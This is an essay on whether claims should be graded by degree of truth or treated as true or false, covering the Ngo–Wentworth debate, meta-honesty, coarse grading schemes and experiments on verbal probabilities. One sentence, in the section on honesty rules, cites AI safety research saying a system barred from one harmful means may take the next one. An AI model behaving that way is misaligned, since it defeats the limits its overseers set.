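Richard Ngo argued for degrees of truth in *Why I'm not a Bayesian*. The Bayesians he was criticising assign credences to claims that are either true or false, and revise those credences by the rules of probability. Several Bayesians replied in the comments, and the researcher John Wentworth gave the fullest reply. He agrees that people should reason with large models instead of separate sentences, but thinks degrees of truth record the wrong thing.

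One of Ngo's examples was a shop roughly 500 metres from his house. Wentworth says the useful thing to know is how many metres off that figure might be. Someone who hears "within 50 metres" knows when to start looking for the shop, while someone who hears that the claim is 0.9 true doesn't. The word "large" means different things for a mouse and a house, and a listener needs to know which meaning the speaker has in mind. A degree of truth could at best indicate how much the answer depends on context, not what the context is.

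Ngo replied that sometimes there is no meaning to find. Suppose a friend says, "Humanity will be extinct in 100 years." He has never thought about whether humanity would count as extinct if our descendants had altered their genes until they were a different species, or if everyone lived on as a computer simulation or lay frozen in the hope of revival. So no fact about him settles which of these cases he meant to include.

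Wentworth treats the meaning as a hidden variable, something a reasoner has beliefs about but can't observe directly. Suppose a listener thinks the friend might mean that nobody is left in any form (the narrow reading), that nobody is left with a living body (the middle reading) or that no living member of our species is left (the wide reading). The results for the claim below use made-up probabilities for each future.

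| Humanity in 100 years | Probability | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People much like us | 0.70 | False | False | False |
| Descendants of a different species | 0.12 | False | False | True |
| Everyone simulated | 0.08 | False | True | True |
| Everyone frozen | 0.02 | False | True | True |
| Nobody | 0.08 | True | True | True |
| **Chance that the claim is true** | | **0.08** | **0.18** | **0.30** |

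If the listener gives the three readings probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, her overall probability for the claim is 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.30, or about 0.17.

Someone who believed in degrees of truth would instead grade how true the claim is in each future. She might call it 0.3 true if our descendants are a different species, 0.5 true if everyone is simulated or frozen, and completely true if nobody is left. Its average degree of truth over the five futures is also 0.17, so the two treatments can agree exactly on a single forecast.

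The Bayesian and the believer in degrees of truth respond differently when the friend adds that simulated people would count as extinct. This rules out the narrow reading, so the Bayesian raises her probability for the middle reading to 0.4 and for the wide one to 0.6, which raises her probability for the claim to 0.25. She has also learned that he would probably count a different species as extinction, although he didn't mention it. The believer in degrees of truth can raise her grade for simulated people to 1, but the rules of fuzzy logic don't determine whether she should change her grade for the different species.

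The Bayesian treatment has an odd consequence, though. If the friend never explains himself and everyone is simulated 100 years later, the listener still gives his claim a probability of 0.5, and nothing she could observe would settle it. Wentworth accepts this and compares it to estimating the temperature of a gas from the velocities of its particles. Temperature is a useful idea even though some uncertainty about it can remain after everything has been measured. If a gas consists of 200 particles moving along a line, measuring every velocity exactly still leaves the estimate of its temperature uncertain by about 10%.

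The comparison is imperfect, because more particles would reduce the uncertainty about temperature, while more facts about a friend who never considered simulated people might not help at all. Ngo thinks Wentworth has confused vagueness, which doesn't follow the laws of probability, with uncertainty, which does. Suppose Wentworth gives "The Earth is a sphere" a credence of 0.8 to allow for the vagueness of "sphere". He must then give at least 0.8 to the plainly false conclusion that Ngo drew from it, that all points on the Earth's surface are equally far from its centre.

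Ngo expects clever replies to this argument but doubts that they deal with the core problem. One reply seems good enough for this example. If "sphere" means a roughly round thing, the Earth is one, but the points on its surface need only be roughly equally far from its centre. If "sphere" means a perfect sphere, the Earth isn't one. The false conclusion doesn't follow from a true claim on either reading, so the 0.8 doesn't carry over to it.

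Wentworth also suggests treating vague words as clusters of similar things. Suppose quick painkillers take 30 minutes on average and slow ones 90, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes in each group, and the two kinds are equally common. A painkiller that takes 50 minutes belongs to the quick group with probability 0.82. It can't belong to both groups, so "It works quickly and it doesn't" has probability 0, whereas in the simplest fuzzy logic it would be partly true.

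A commenter objected that something can certainly belong to a cluster and still be an unusual member of it. An ostrich is definitely a bird, but anyone predicting whether it flies should also know that it is an atypical one. The objection is fair, but it is a reason to record how typical the ostrich is, not to call "An ostrich is a bird" only partly true.

Another commenter defended degrees of truth with the liar paradox. If "This sentence is false" is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. But if its degree of truth is *v*, then *v* = 1 − *v*, so *v* = 1/2 and the contradiction disappears. Adding "half true" as a third option isn't enough, because "This sentence is either false or half true" can't be true, false or half true. A full scale from 0 to 1 solves that too, provided that degrees of truth never jump, because every continuous function from that scale to itself leaves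 at least one number unchanged. However, this rules out saying exactly that a sentence is "less than completely true", since that would require a jump at 1. Wentworth allows that sentences about their own truth may need something of this kind. But doctors rarely need such sentences when they talk to patients, so the paradox gives little reason to grade "It works quickly".

A simpler suggestion from the comments is to replace a vague word with more exact ones until nothing important depends on the vagueness. The friend could give a probability for each of the five futures instead of using the word "extinct". A critic pointed out that the new words will be vague too, because people don't think in perfectly exact concepts. Being exact also takes work, and a vague forecast is often much quicker to make. Neither objection seems decisive, since the speaker only has to remove the vagueness that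 could change somebody's decision.

### Claims that can be held against their author

If a builder says "Your kitchen will be finished by 1 June", the customer can check on 1 June whether he was right. If he says "The kitchen is largely on schedule" and there is still no sink on 2 June, the customer may have trouble proving him wrong, because he can point out that the cupboards are up or that he never said which schedule he meant.

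Arbital was a website where people posted claims and voted on them. In a discussion of the claim *Arbital claims are significantly more useful when they are fairly well-specified and unambiguous*, one user proposed a test for badly specified claims, which was to ask whether two people with opposing views could both strongly agree with the claim. "The kitchen is largely on schedule" fails this test because a customer who expects to cook on Monday and a builder who expects to finish in August could both agree with it.

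The claim about claims also failed. Its author had added a note saying that "significantly more useful" meant at least 30% more valuable to people sharing models. A user who had traded on prediction markets for years agreed with the sentiment but voted neutral. He couldn't tell how to measure the value or distinguish 20% more from 40% more, so he had no idea what the world would look like if the claim were false. The number had made the claim sound more exact without making it easier to check. The author replied that the note had partly been an experiment in removing ambiguity, which was harder than expected.

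Vague claims still have some use. Another user thought they could quickly show where people stood, and one said the best claim on the site so far was a poorly specified one about whether a charitable movement's message discouraged creativity.

The main reply to the argument from accountability is that the argument applies to vague claims, not to all graded ones. "I'm 80% sure your kitchen will be finished by 1 June" has a definite date, so a scoring rule can be applied to it. It is also easier to bet on than the plain promise "It will be finished by 1 June", because it fixes the odds. A builder who means it should be willing to risk £4 to win £1, whereas the plain promise leaves unclear whether he would risk £4 or £40 for the same £1.

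But the builder who said 80% can always excuse a single failure, since he allowed for one time in five. His customer has to look at his record:

- If he has made 10 such forecasts and only 6 came true, he could easily have been unlucky, because that many failures or more would happen about 12% of the time to someone whose 80% was exactly right.
- If he has made 100 and only 60 came true, luck is no longer a believable excuse, because it would happen less than once in 10,000 times. (Both figures assume that one late kitchen doesn't make the next one late.)

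Most people hire a builder only once, so they may never see the builder's track record. A promise to finish by a set date, with a penalty for missing it, protects them better than a well-calibrated probability. Probabilities suit weather forecasters and others who make many similar claims in public.

Even then, the claim being forecast has to be either true or false. The quadratic rule compares the stated probability with a 1 or a 0, so somebody must be able to decide whether the kitchen is finished. If the builder forecast an 80% chance that it would be "mostly finished", he and the customer could argue about his score just as they could have argued about his promise. The best argument for keeping claims true or false may therefore be that degrees of confidence depend on such claims.

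### The rule against literal falsehood

In *Meta-Honesty* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a rule he grew up with: "Don't say things that are literally false." He calls it the wizard's code, after a novel by Ursula K. Le Guin in which a wizard may keep the truth to himself, but whatever he says is true. The rule forbids saying what you believe to be literally false when listeners will probably go on believing that you think it's true. It allows jokes, quotations and silence.

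Yudkowsky sees three advantages in a rule of saying only what is literally true. People who know that a speaker keeps the rule can trust him more, because if he said something false he would be breaking a serious commitment, not just telling an ordinary lie. Asking of every sentence "Is this statement actually and literally true?" trains the speaker to notice his own half-truths. Yudkowsky also thinks that saying only true things is good for one's soul.

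All three depend on the rule being simple enough to apply in the middle of a conversation. A speaker who had to keep his average accuracy above 0.8 could always tell himself that one bad sentence wouldn't matter. Yudkowsky thinks people give little weight to any rule that isn't labelled absolute, so they call "Don't kill" absolute while quietly making exceptions for soldiers.

He doesn't think the rule against falsehood is absolute either. He would lie to Nazis looking for people hidden in the attic. Refusing to answer would give the secret away unless he also refused whenever he had nothing to hide. The rule also favours people who are quick with words, so he has never urged others to adopt it. Someone who feels dreadful and is asked "How are you?" must think of a true answer, such as "Getting along", before her pause gives her away.

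It may also do less for listeners than for speakers. Yudkowsky cites *The surprising costs of silence*, which reports seven experiments with 3,883 participants. Speakers often thought it more ethical to leave information out than to tell a kind lie, while listeners often thought the opposite.

Yudkowsky's alternative is to be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and to be completely honest about when you would lie. Suppose a friend thinks there is a 90% chance that he was at home last night, 6% that he was at the cinema, 3% that he was on a secret date and 1% that he was hiding a fugitive. He says he was at home. She knows from earlier conversations that he wouldn't lie about the cinema, and that he would decline to answer if he had been on a secret date. That leaves only being at home or hiding a fugitive, so she can be 98.9% sure he was at home. If he was hiding a fugitive,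 he has deceived her, as Yudkowsky admits, but she knew in advance that he might lie about that.

Zack Davis replied in *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases* (2019) that the question "Is this literally true?" is ambiguous. It can mean "Is this true as my audience will understand it?", which is hard to know, or "Is there some way of reading this that makes it true?", which rules out very little. Davis can't remember when he last told an outright lie, because he hardly ever needs to. Someone who wants to mislead but has sworn not to lie will choose the nearest method the rule allows, such as selective reporting or using one word in two senses. Davis borrows this point from research on AI safety, where a system barred from using one harmful means to its goal may use the next one.

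Davis's main example comes from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. A government institute wants to discredit a new alloy that its own researchers failed to invent. Davis imagines the young scientist who has to write the report, even though every test shows the alloy is better than steel. The scientist writes that the metal might crack after heavy use, that an unknown molecular reaction can't be entirely discounted, and that questions remain about unusual stress. After each sentence he asks himself whether it is literally true, and each time it is. Readers who knew the institute's motives could reason that the alloy must be excellent if this was the worst the institute could say about it, but the public trusts the institute and concludes the metal is dangerous.

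A graded claim would help here. If the scientist had to replace "might" with a probability, he would write something like "There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will crack", and the warning would be much less alarming. He could still cause alarm by listing forty such risks and leaving out that steel has worse ones.

A commenter on Davis's essay, who treats patients, defended the simple rule by separating ideals from duties and laws. "Don't mislead" is an ideal that would make the world better if everyone followed it. "Don't lie" is a duty that people can enforce on each other through reputation, even when some of them are foolish or malicious. The law forbids still less. (The commenter says it forbids only lying under oath or in a formal police interview, which is too narrow, since US securities and consumer law also cover some misleading statements.)

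The commenter's own work shows why enforcement needs a clear line. Patients sometimes ask for the newest drug. The commenter tells them that it has passed a few small trials, but that doctors often discover dangerous problems in the first year or two of wider use, so an older drug is safer. This sounds much like the report on the alloy. The difference is that new drugs do often have such problems. Even so, a crowd set on punishing the institute might well punish the doctor too.

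Some made-up numbers show how bad this could get. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 public warnings are dishonest.

| Rule | How often the crowd judges correctly | Dishonest speakers it condemns | Honest speakers it condemns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish misleading warnings | 80% | 40 | 190 |
| Punish outright falsehoods | 99% | About 50 | About 10 |

The second row assumes that all 50 dishonest speakers told outright lies. Under the first rule, more than four fifths of the people the crowd condemns have done nothing wrong. Under the second, most of the people it condemns are guilty, but a clever writer like the young scientist escapes condemnation.

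Davis agrees that the narrow rule against falsehood has some value, because an enemy who can only select harmful truths is more limited than one who can make things up. He also says he has no better theory of honesty. Another commenter noted that Yudkowsky's proposal starts by asking for unusual honesty, and an unusually honest person wouldn't have written the report. So the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The rule works fairly well as a minimum that others can enforce, but a speaker who treats it as the whole of honesty can still mislead people.

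### When a pass mark tells people more than a score

A coarse verdict may leave the public better informed than an exact score would. The economists Harbaugh and Rasmusen show in *Coarse Grades* how this can happen when people choose whether to be graded.

Suppose guest houses vary in quality from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Each owner knows her house's quality and wants guests to think it is as high as possible. An inspector can measure quality exactly, but an inspection takes time and trouble, which the owner counts as a loss of *c* on the same scale as quality.

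If the inspector publishes exact scores, only the better houses will apply. Let *x* be the quality of a house whose owner is indifferent between applying and not applying. Guests assume that houses without a score are average for the range from 0 to *x*, which is *x*/2. If *c* is the cost of applying, then *x* − *c* = *x*/2, so *x* = 2*c*. With a cost of 0.4, only houses above 0.8 apply, and guests can't tell the other four fifths apart.

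Now suppose the inspector publishes only a pass, given to houses with a quality above 0.5. Guests estimate 0.75 for a house that passed and 0.25 for one without a pass. A pass therefore raises the estimate by 0.5 and costs 0.4, so every owner of a house above 0.5 applies. The owner of a house with a quality of 0.7 would not have paid for an exact score, which would have left her with 0.3 after the cost, compared with 0.4 if she had stayed away. But she will gladly pay for a pass, because it puts her house in the same group as the best ones.

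Harbaugh and Rasmusen also describe an "honours" scheme, which gives a plain pass to middling houses (in this example, those from *c* to 2*c*) and an exact score to the best (those above 2*c*). The table shows the mean squared error of guests' estimates, which would be 0.083 without inspections.

| Scheme | Formula | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.3 | *c* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | (2/3)*c*³ | 0.0007 | 0.0180 | 0.0427 |
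| Pass or nothing | 1/48 | 0.0208 | 0.0208 | 0.0208 |
| Honours | (1/6)*c*³ | 0.0002 | 0.0045 | 0.0107 |

The honours scheme is always four times as good as exact scores here, because it splits the houses that would have stayed away into two smaller groups. The plain pass does better than exact scores when an inspection costs more than about 0.315.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that in their model exact scores are never the most informative scheme, and that the most informative is always either pass-fail or honours. Which of the two is more informative depends on the cost of inspection and on how quality varies. If poor houses are more common than good ones and inspections are expensive, pass-fail can be more informative, because honours takes the best houses out of the passing group and makes a pass worth less. If good houses are more common, exact scores can attract no owners at a cost that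 many would still pay for a pass.

Real labels fit the pattern. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary environmental labels from richer countries. Only 5 of these gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all 5 mandatory labels did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use. Five mandatory labels aren't many, though, and certifiers may have other reasons to be vague, such as pleasing the firms that pay them.

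The argument depends on inspections being voluntary and costly. If the law required every guest house to be inspected, exact scores would leave guests with no error. If inspections cost nothing, nearly every owner would want a score, as in the argument about sellers who can prove their quality. Readers don't need a newspaper's permission to grade its articles, so the model gives them no reason to prefer a coarse verdict. The model applies better to a forecaster who chooses whether to submit her predictions for scoring, or a charity that chooses whether to open its accounts.

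It also isn't an argument that quality itself is two-valued. The inspector measures each house on a fine scale and then draws a line across it, and the line is useful because of how owners respond. (In Crawford and Sobel's model, coarse reports come from a speaker whom the listener can't fully trust, but here everyone trusts the inspector.)

### Ten accurate claims in a misleading survey

So far, both sides have judged one claim at a time. Suppose a house needs £5,000 of minor repairs and has cracked foundations that will cost another £60,000 to fix. Two surveyors inspect it and make ten claims each, which an expert later grades from 0 to 1 for accuracy and precision. The first surveyor writes only about easy subjects, such as the age of the roof and the state of the boiler, and scores 0.97 on every claim. The second makes nine of the same claims with the same scores, but replaces the tenth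 with a rough estimate of the cost of fixing the foundations, which scores only 0.60.

| | First surveyor | Second surveyor |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 10 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 |
| Average grade | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Buyer's estimate of repairs | £5,000 | £55,000 |
| Actual cost of repairs | £65,000 | £65,000 |

Judging the claims true or false doesn't distinguish between the surveyors, and grading them by degree ranks the wrong surveyor first. A surveyor who wants a high average grade does best to avoid questions that are hard to answer exactly, and those are often the ones that matter. One Arbital user saw a similar limit in that site's format, arguing that if single claims are the basic units, all the interesting conversation happens a level above them, where people combine claims into an argument.

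An obvious remedy is to grade the whole survey by its effect on the buyer's beliefs. Before either surveyor starts, somebody could write down the questions that matter to a buyer, and afterwards see how well a buyer can answer them. Suppose the questions are whether the roof, the boiler and the foundations will need major repairs within five years, and the true answers are no, no and yes. After reading the first survey, a buyer puts the probabilities of these repairs at 0.02, 0.02 and 0.10. The last is low because she takes the survey's silence about the foundations as good news. After reading the second, which was a little less thorough about the roof and the boiler, she puts them at 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90.

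With equal weights, the buyer's quadratic scores add up to 0.81 after the first survey and 0.015 after the second. Lower scores are better, so the second surveyor now wins easily. He would lose only if the foundations counted for less than about a 190th as much as the roof, which no buyer would accept. In a case like this, people can disagree widely about the weights and still agree on which survey is better.

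Other cases are much closer. Suppose two newspapers explain a plan for a new bypass. Readers of the first have an average error of 0.05 about its effect on traffic and 0.40 about noise, while readers of the second have errors of 0.30 and 0.10. The first newspaper's account is better if traffic gets more than about 55% of the weight, and otherwise the second's is. The result therefore depends on who sets the weights, and commuters and people who live beside the route will disagree about what they should be.

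None of the candidates for the job is ideal:

- The newspaper or surveyor knows the subject best, but has an interest in choosing weights that make its own work look good.
- The reader knows what she cares about, but she may not know which questions to ask. A first-time buyer may never have heard of subsidence.
- A professional body or regulator can draw up a standard list, which at least prevents a surveyor from quietly skipping the foundations. But a list suits the average buyer, it goes out of date, and the people being graded will lobby over what goes on it.

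For house surveys, a standard list seems good enough, because most buyers want to avoid the same expensive surprises. For a political dispute such as the bypass, it would be better to publish the error on each question separately and let readers apply their own weights. Someone still has to choose the questions, and readers can't weight one that nobody thought to include.

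## What experiments show about graded and two-valued claims

A house buyer gains from a surveyor's graded claims only if the grades carry information that "true" or "false" would lose, the surveyor uses them honestly, and the buyer understands them. Researchers have tested all three conditions, though mostly with single claims rather than whole survey reports.

### What a crowd's probabilities add

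In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) asked 376 Americans to judge the same 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of which were true. One claim was that the first handheld digital calculator was manufactured in the 1960s. Participants had 20 seconds to rate each claim by clicking on a bar running from 0% to 100%, and they produced 451,200 ratings over six sessions.

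The researchers then combined the ratings in several ways. They counted a result as correct if it fell on the right side of 50%.

| Way of combining the ratings | Accuracy with many ratings per claim |
|---|---|
| Pick one person's rating at random | 62% |
| Majority vote | 70% |
| Average the probabilities | 75% |
| Average the log-odds | 77% |
| Correct each person's ratings, then average the log-odds | 82% |
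| Learn how each person uses the scale, without knowing any answers | 83% |

The majority vote uses only which side of 50% each person's rating is on, while the other methods for combining ratings also use how far the rating is from 50%. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

Suppose four people rate a claim at 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.99. The claim is judged false by a vote of three to one, and also by the average rating, which is 0.47. But the log-odds, −0.85 three times and 4.60 once, average 0.51, which corresponds to a probability of 0.63, so by this method the claim is judged true. Averaging log-odds gives the fourth person much more influence because odds of 99 to 1 are very strong. This makes the result more accurate if she knows something the others don't, but less accurate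 if she is only overconfident.

Participants were overconfident on average, but some were much worse than others. To correct for this, the researchers used 600 claims with known answers to estimate how far each person exaggerated. If someone's log-odds are three times too large, for example, his 0.95 should count as about 0.73. Correcting each person separately helped, but applying one correction to everybody didn't, so the improvement came from knowing who was overconfident.

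The method in the last row of the table doesn't require knowing the correct answers in advance. A computer starts with a guess about which claims are true and uses it to estimate how reliable each person is. It then uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats the process.

Grades clearly helped here. Averaging people's probabilities instead of counting their votes would get about 60 more of the 1,200 claims right. The jump to 83% comes mostly from learning about individual people, which a computer can also do with votes. But when the researchers gave a similar method only the votes, it did worse than the method that used full ratings.

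However, the researchers in this experiment didn't ask people to vote; they turned each probability into a vote by checking which side of 0.5 it was on. That shows how much information a group loses by discarding its probabilities, but people who had to choose between "true" and "false" might have thought about the claims differently. The participants were also acting in good faith. A group of liars could build up a good record on easy claims and then distort the method's results on the few they cared about.

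The result doesn't favour degrees of truth either. Every claim was true or false and the ratings were credences, so the experiment fits the Bayesian view that degrees belong in people's confidence. The experiment depended on having two-valued answers to check the ratings against.

### When speakers choose words over numbers

In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) studied speakers who, unlike the trivia players, had a reason to mislead. Their paper was part of *Advances in Behavioral Economics* (2026), a session at the American Economic Association's January meeting in Philadelphia.

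In their first experiment, 500 people acted as senders and another 500 as receivers. Each sender saw what share of the balls in a box were red. She wrote one message with a number ("The chance that you will draw a red ball is 57 percent") and another with a word from a menu of 13 ("It is probable that you will draw a red ball"). Then she said which one she preferred to send. The researchers sometimes sent the other one, so she had a reason to take both seriously. Each receiver read a message and guessed the chance of drawing red.

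Sometimes senders had a better chance of a bonus if the receiver guessed accurately, sometimes if the guess was high, and sometimes if it was low. Half of the senders chose between a number and a word, and the other half chose between a number and a range ten points wide, such as "between 55 and 65 percent".

| What the sender wanted | Chose words over a number | Chose a range over a number |
|---|---|---|
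| An accurate guess | 14% | 22% |
| A high guess | 35% | 51% |
| A low guess | 40% | 54% |

Most senders didn't want to state a false number. When they wanted a high or low guess, about three quarters of their numbers still overstated or understated the truth by no more than 3 points. Many were less careful with words. In 28% of cases, the sender's word was slanted by more than 3 points but her number wasn't, whereas the reverse happened in only 2%. (Thaler and colleagues converted words into numbers by asking the senders what they thought other people would take each word to mean.)

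This resembles the paltering experiments, in which people were more willing to mislead a buyer when they could do it with a true statement. "Probable" could mean 51% or 81%, so a sender can tell herself that it fits a 57% chance. Senders also seemed aware of this advantage, since 84% said afterwards that they would prefer words to numbers in real life if they wanted to make lying easier.

The receivers paid for it. The table shows how far their guesses were from the truth, on average.

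| What the sender wanted | After a number | After words |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | 2.5 points | 8.7 points |
| A high or low guess | 12.9 points | 26.1 points |

Words roughly doubled the error when the sender wanted to persuade and more than tripled it when the sender was trying to help, so vague wording does some harm even without a motive to mislead.

Half of the receivers knew what their sender wanted, but knowing this hardly changed their guesses. When a sender wanted a high guess, receivers would have done better to guess about 6 points lower after a number and 16 points lower after words. Real listeners can apparently improve their guesses this way, unlike those in Crawford and Sobel's model, who already allow fully for the speaker's bias. Many players in the disclosure experiments could likewise have done better by being more suspicious of silence.

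In the second experiment, 145 social scientists described the results of real studies to 66 government policymakers. One study found that a letter raised the share of people with health insurance by 1.2 percentage points. Some of the scientists had a better chance of a bonus if the policymaker estimated the effect accurately, and they chose words 13% of the time. Others had a better chance if the estimate was high, and they chose words 41% of the time.

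Scientists who wanted a high estimate wrote numbers that were 13% larger than the other group's, but chose words that implied effects 49% larger. They shifted from words like "small" and "modest" to words like "considerable" and "substantial", which rose from 31% of their choices to 54%, but rarely used words as strong as "enormous". They were also more likely to choose words over numbers when the true effect was small and a number would have been least impressive.

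Policymakers gave estimates about 22% higher when the scientist wanted a high estimate. The sample was too small to tell whether words persuaded them more than numbers did.

These results don't show that scientists usually exaggerate, because Thaler and colleagues assigned the participants their goals, and the exchange was anonymous and happened only once. A real scientist who called a tiny effect "substantial" might lose the trust of people she would deal with again. On the other hand, she might have a stronger motive to exaggerate, since a grant is worth far more than a $10 bonus.

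The experiments also don't compare graded claims with two-valued ones. "Probable" and "57%" are both graded claims, so the experiments show that a vague scale gives speakers room to slant. A numerical range also gives them some room. If the true chance is 57%, a sender could truthfully say "50 to 60" or "55 to 65", and the middle of the second range is 3 points too high. But a listener can see how wide a range is, and the middle of a narrow range can't be far from the true chance if the claim is true. That is a good reason to judge a graded claim partly by its width.

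### What readers take "likely" to mean

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, uses a fixed vocabulary for probabilities. "Very likely" means more than 90%, "likely" more than 66%, "unlikely" less than 33% and "very unlikely" less than 10%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether the public reads these words as the IPCC intends.

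*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study that collected almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples of people in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and gave the probability they thought each sentence was meant to convey. In every sample, their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most people put "very likely" at around 70%.

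If events the IPCC calls "very likely" happen 95% of the time, a reader who gives them a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.95 more than doubles her average squared error, from about 0.05 to 0.11.

One group could look up the official meanings in a table, while the other saw them beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Putting the meanings beside the words raised the share of answers that matched them from 27% to 40%, and roughly doubled it for the two most extreme terms. The table didn't help much because people opened it only about one time in eight.

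Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar experiment with 924 people, using statements from US intelligence reports and the intelligence agencies' official vocabulary. They asked participants for their lowest, highest and best estimates of what each phrase meant, and measured how much the range from lowest to highest overlapped with the official one. If "very unlikely" officially means 5–20% and a reader says 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, so the overlap is 53%.

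Average overlap was 32% for readers who saw only words and 66% for those who saw the official range in brackets. Putting the ranges in a linked table, or in a box that appeared when readers moved the mouse over the words, made much less difference.

It's surprising that the brackets didn't do better, since they contained the answer. Some readers may have thought the authors were exaggerating or being cautious, and others may have given their own opinion about the event. The official ranges may also be part of the problem, since few people would guess that the IPCC's "likely" includes everything its "very likely" covers.

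Budescu therefore recommends changing the definitions as well as printing the numbers. He and his colleagues asked Americans what the four phrases meant to them in daily life and drew new boundaries from the answers. About 40% of the answers from British and Australian participants matched these boundaries, compared with 26% under the IPCC's definitions. Redefining the words thus raised the share of matching answers about as much as printing the official numbers had in the earlier comparison, although it doesn't help a scientist who needs a short way to say "more than 90%".

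Research on medicine leaflets shows the same shift towards the middle of the scale, but from the opposite end. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a systematic review, describes a study of 120 patients taking statins, which lower cholesterol.

| Term for a side effect | Average estimate from the word | Average estimate from the matching number |
|---|---|---|
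| "Common" | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| "Rare" | 18.0% | 2.1% |

A patient who thinks a rare side effect will happen to nearly one person in five has a strong reason to stop taking her tablets. In another study in the review, with 187 participants, giving the number of people affected made estimates more accurate for two of four side effects. Readers were also more satisfied with leaflets that used numbers than with those that used words, which is some evidence that people don't mind numbers.

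These studies are good evidence for one kind of graded claim over another. They don't show how readers would have interpreted a two-valued claim such as "Heat waves will become more frequent". Some readers would presumably have taken that as certain, which is closer to a 95% chance than 70% is. But a reader who took every "likely" claim as certain would often be badly wrong.

### What a word suggests besides a probability

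A listener can get the probability right and still draw a false conclusion from the speaker's wording. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues report eight experiments with 4,150 people. They compared "unlikely", which points to the event not happening, with phrases such as "a small possibility", which point to it happening.

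In one experiment, 481 British participants read climate forecasts that used one phrase or the other.

| | "It is unlikely" | "There is a small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability readers inferred | 24% | 19% |
| Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Chose a sea-level rise that none of the climate models had produced | 60% | 11% |

The last row comes from a task in which readers saw a graph of various climate models' predictions and had to complete a sentence about how far the sea would rise. Even people who had read the graph correctly took "unlikely" to suggest a rise beyond the range of the models.

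In a later experiment with 802 people, readers thought more scientists would agree with a forecast when it gave "a small probability" or "a 10–33% probability" of 3 degrees of warming than when it called that much warming "unlikely". The wording made no measurable difference to how worried readers were.

People often say "unlikely" to contradict someone who sounded too sure, so it is reasonable to hear disagreement in the word. In Grice's terms, the disagreement is an implicature, and attaching a probability range to the word won't necessarily cancel it. If one doctor says "You're unlikely to have a serious bleed" and another says "There's a small chance of a serious bleed", they may give the patient the same probability but leave her thinking about different things. Juanchich and colleagues mention a computer game in which players were less likely to flee a landslide described as "unlikely"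 than one described as having "a small probability".

They recommend the positive phrases for climate forecasts. However, they measured how much agreement readers perceived and didn't compare it with the actual agreement. If scientists did disagree about a forecast, "unlikely" could have given readers a more accurate impression of the agreement. The effect was smaller for a forecast about rainfall in Africa than for one about temperature in Australia, so it may depend on what people already believe.

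How much people believe a graded claim is separate from whether they understand it. Receivers in the red-ball experiment called 72% of the messages with numbers "very informative", but only 17% of those with words. People seem to trust a speaker more when the speaker uses numbers, and on average this trust was justified, since numbers led to smaller errors. But receivers were still off by about 13 points when the number came from someone who wanted to persuade them.

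Numbers can also distort how people weigh claims. Knowledge at Wharton's *How numbers drive behavioral decision making* describes research by Linda Chang and colleagues which found that people give extra weight to whatever a speaker has put into numbers. If a doctor says that a drug "relieves pain in 80 of 100 patients, though some have a serious bleed", patients may give the relief more weight just because it has a figure. She could avoid this by giving numbers for both or for neither. A speaker who wants to mislead can put numbers on the claims that help his case and leave the others vague.

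### Whether two assessors would give the same grade

If someone gives a probability of 0.5 to each of 100 trivia claims, we can check whether about 50 of them are true. We can't check fact-checkers' labels such as "mostly true" and "half true" this way, because no later event shows whether a claim was half true. The usual test is whether another assessor would choose the same label.

The trivia experiment gives some reason for doubt, because one person's 0.8 didn't mean the same as another's. Training may not fix this. Wintle and colleagues cite research on weather forecasters who had learned to link particular phrases with particular numbers. Their interpretations of those phrases still varied as much as other people's when the context changed.

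But low agreement on a fine scale doesn't show that a coarse one would be better. Suppose two fact-checkers score each claim from 0 (completely false) to 100 (completely true), and each one's scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 10. They then convert the scores into labels. One system has five labels, with boundaries at 20, 40, 60 and 80. The other has only "true" and "false", with a boundary at 50.

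| Where the claim really belongs | Same label out of five | Same label out of two |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 88% | Nearly 100% |
| 70 | 52% | 96% |
| 60 | 46% | 73% |
| 50 | 52% | 50% |

The two-label system looks far more reliable for most claims, partly because it ignores differences such as the one between 60 and 95. For a claim in the exact middle, the two fact-checkers agree no more often than if they tossed coins, and when they disagree, one calls the claim true and the other false. With five labels, they disagree about as often, but their labels are more than one step apart only about 5% of the time.

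These numbers are made up, but the point holds for real fact-checkers. Anyone comparing the two systems should measure how far apart the labels are as well as how often they match. The choice of claims also matters, because both systems will look consistent if fact-checkers mostly check obvious falsehoods and inconsistent if they mostly check claims that are partly right.

Publishing the judgement itself, such as 58, would avoid the boundaries. Two fact-checkers in this example would typically differ by about 11 points, and a reader could average their scores. But the average helps only if both fact-checkers were grading the same thing, and the reader can't tell that from the scores.

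### A trial with whole accounts

In nearly all of these experiments, people dealt with one claim at a time. A sender could slant the chance of drawing a red ball, but she couldn't talk about the size of the box instead. The disclosure and paltering experiments did let people choose what to reveal, but nobody graded their choices. So these experiments don't show whether readers would form more accurate beliefs if someone graded whole accounts on what they include and how much weight they give it.

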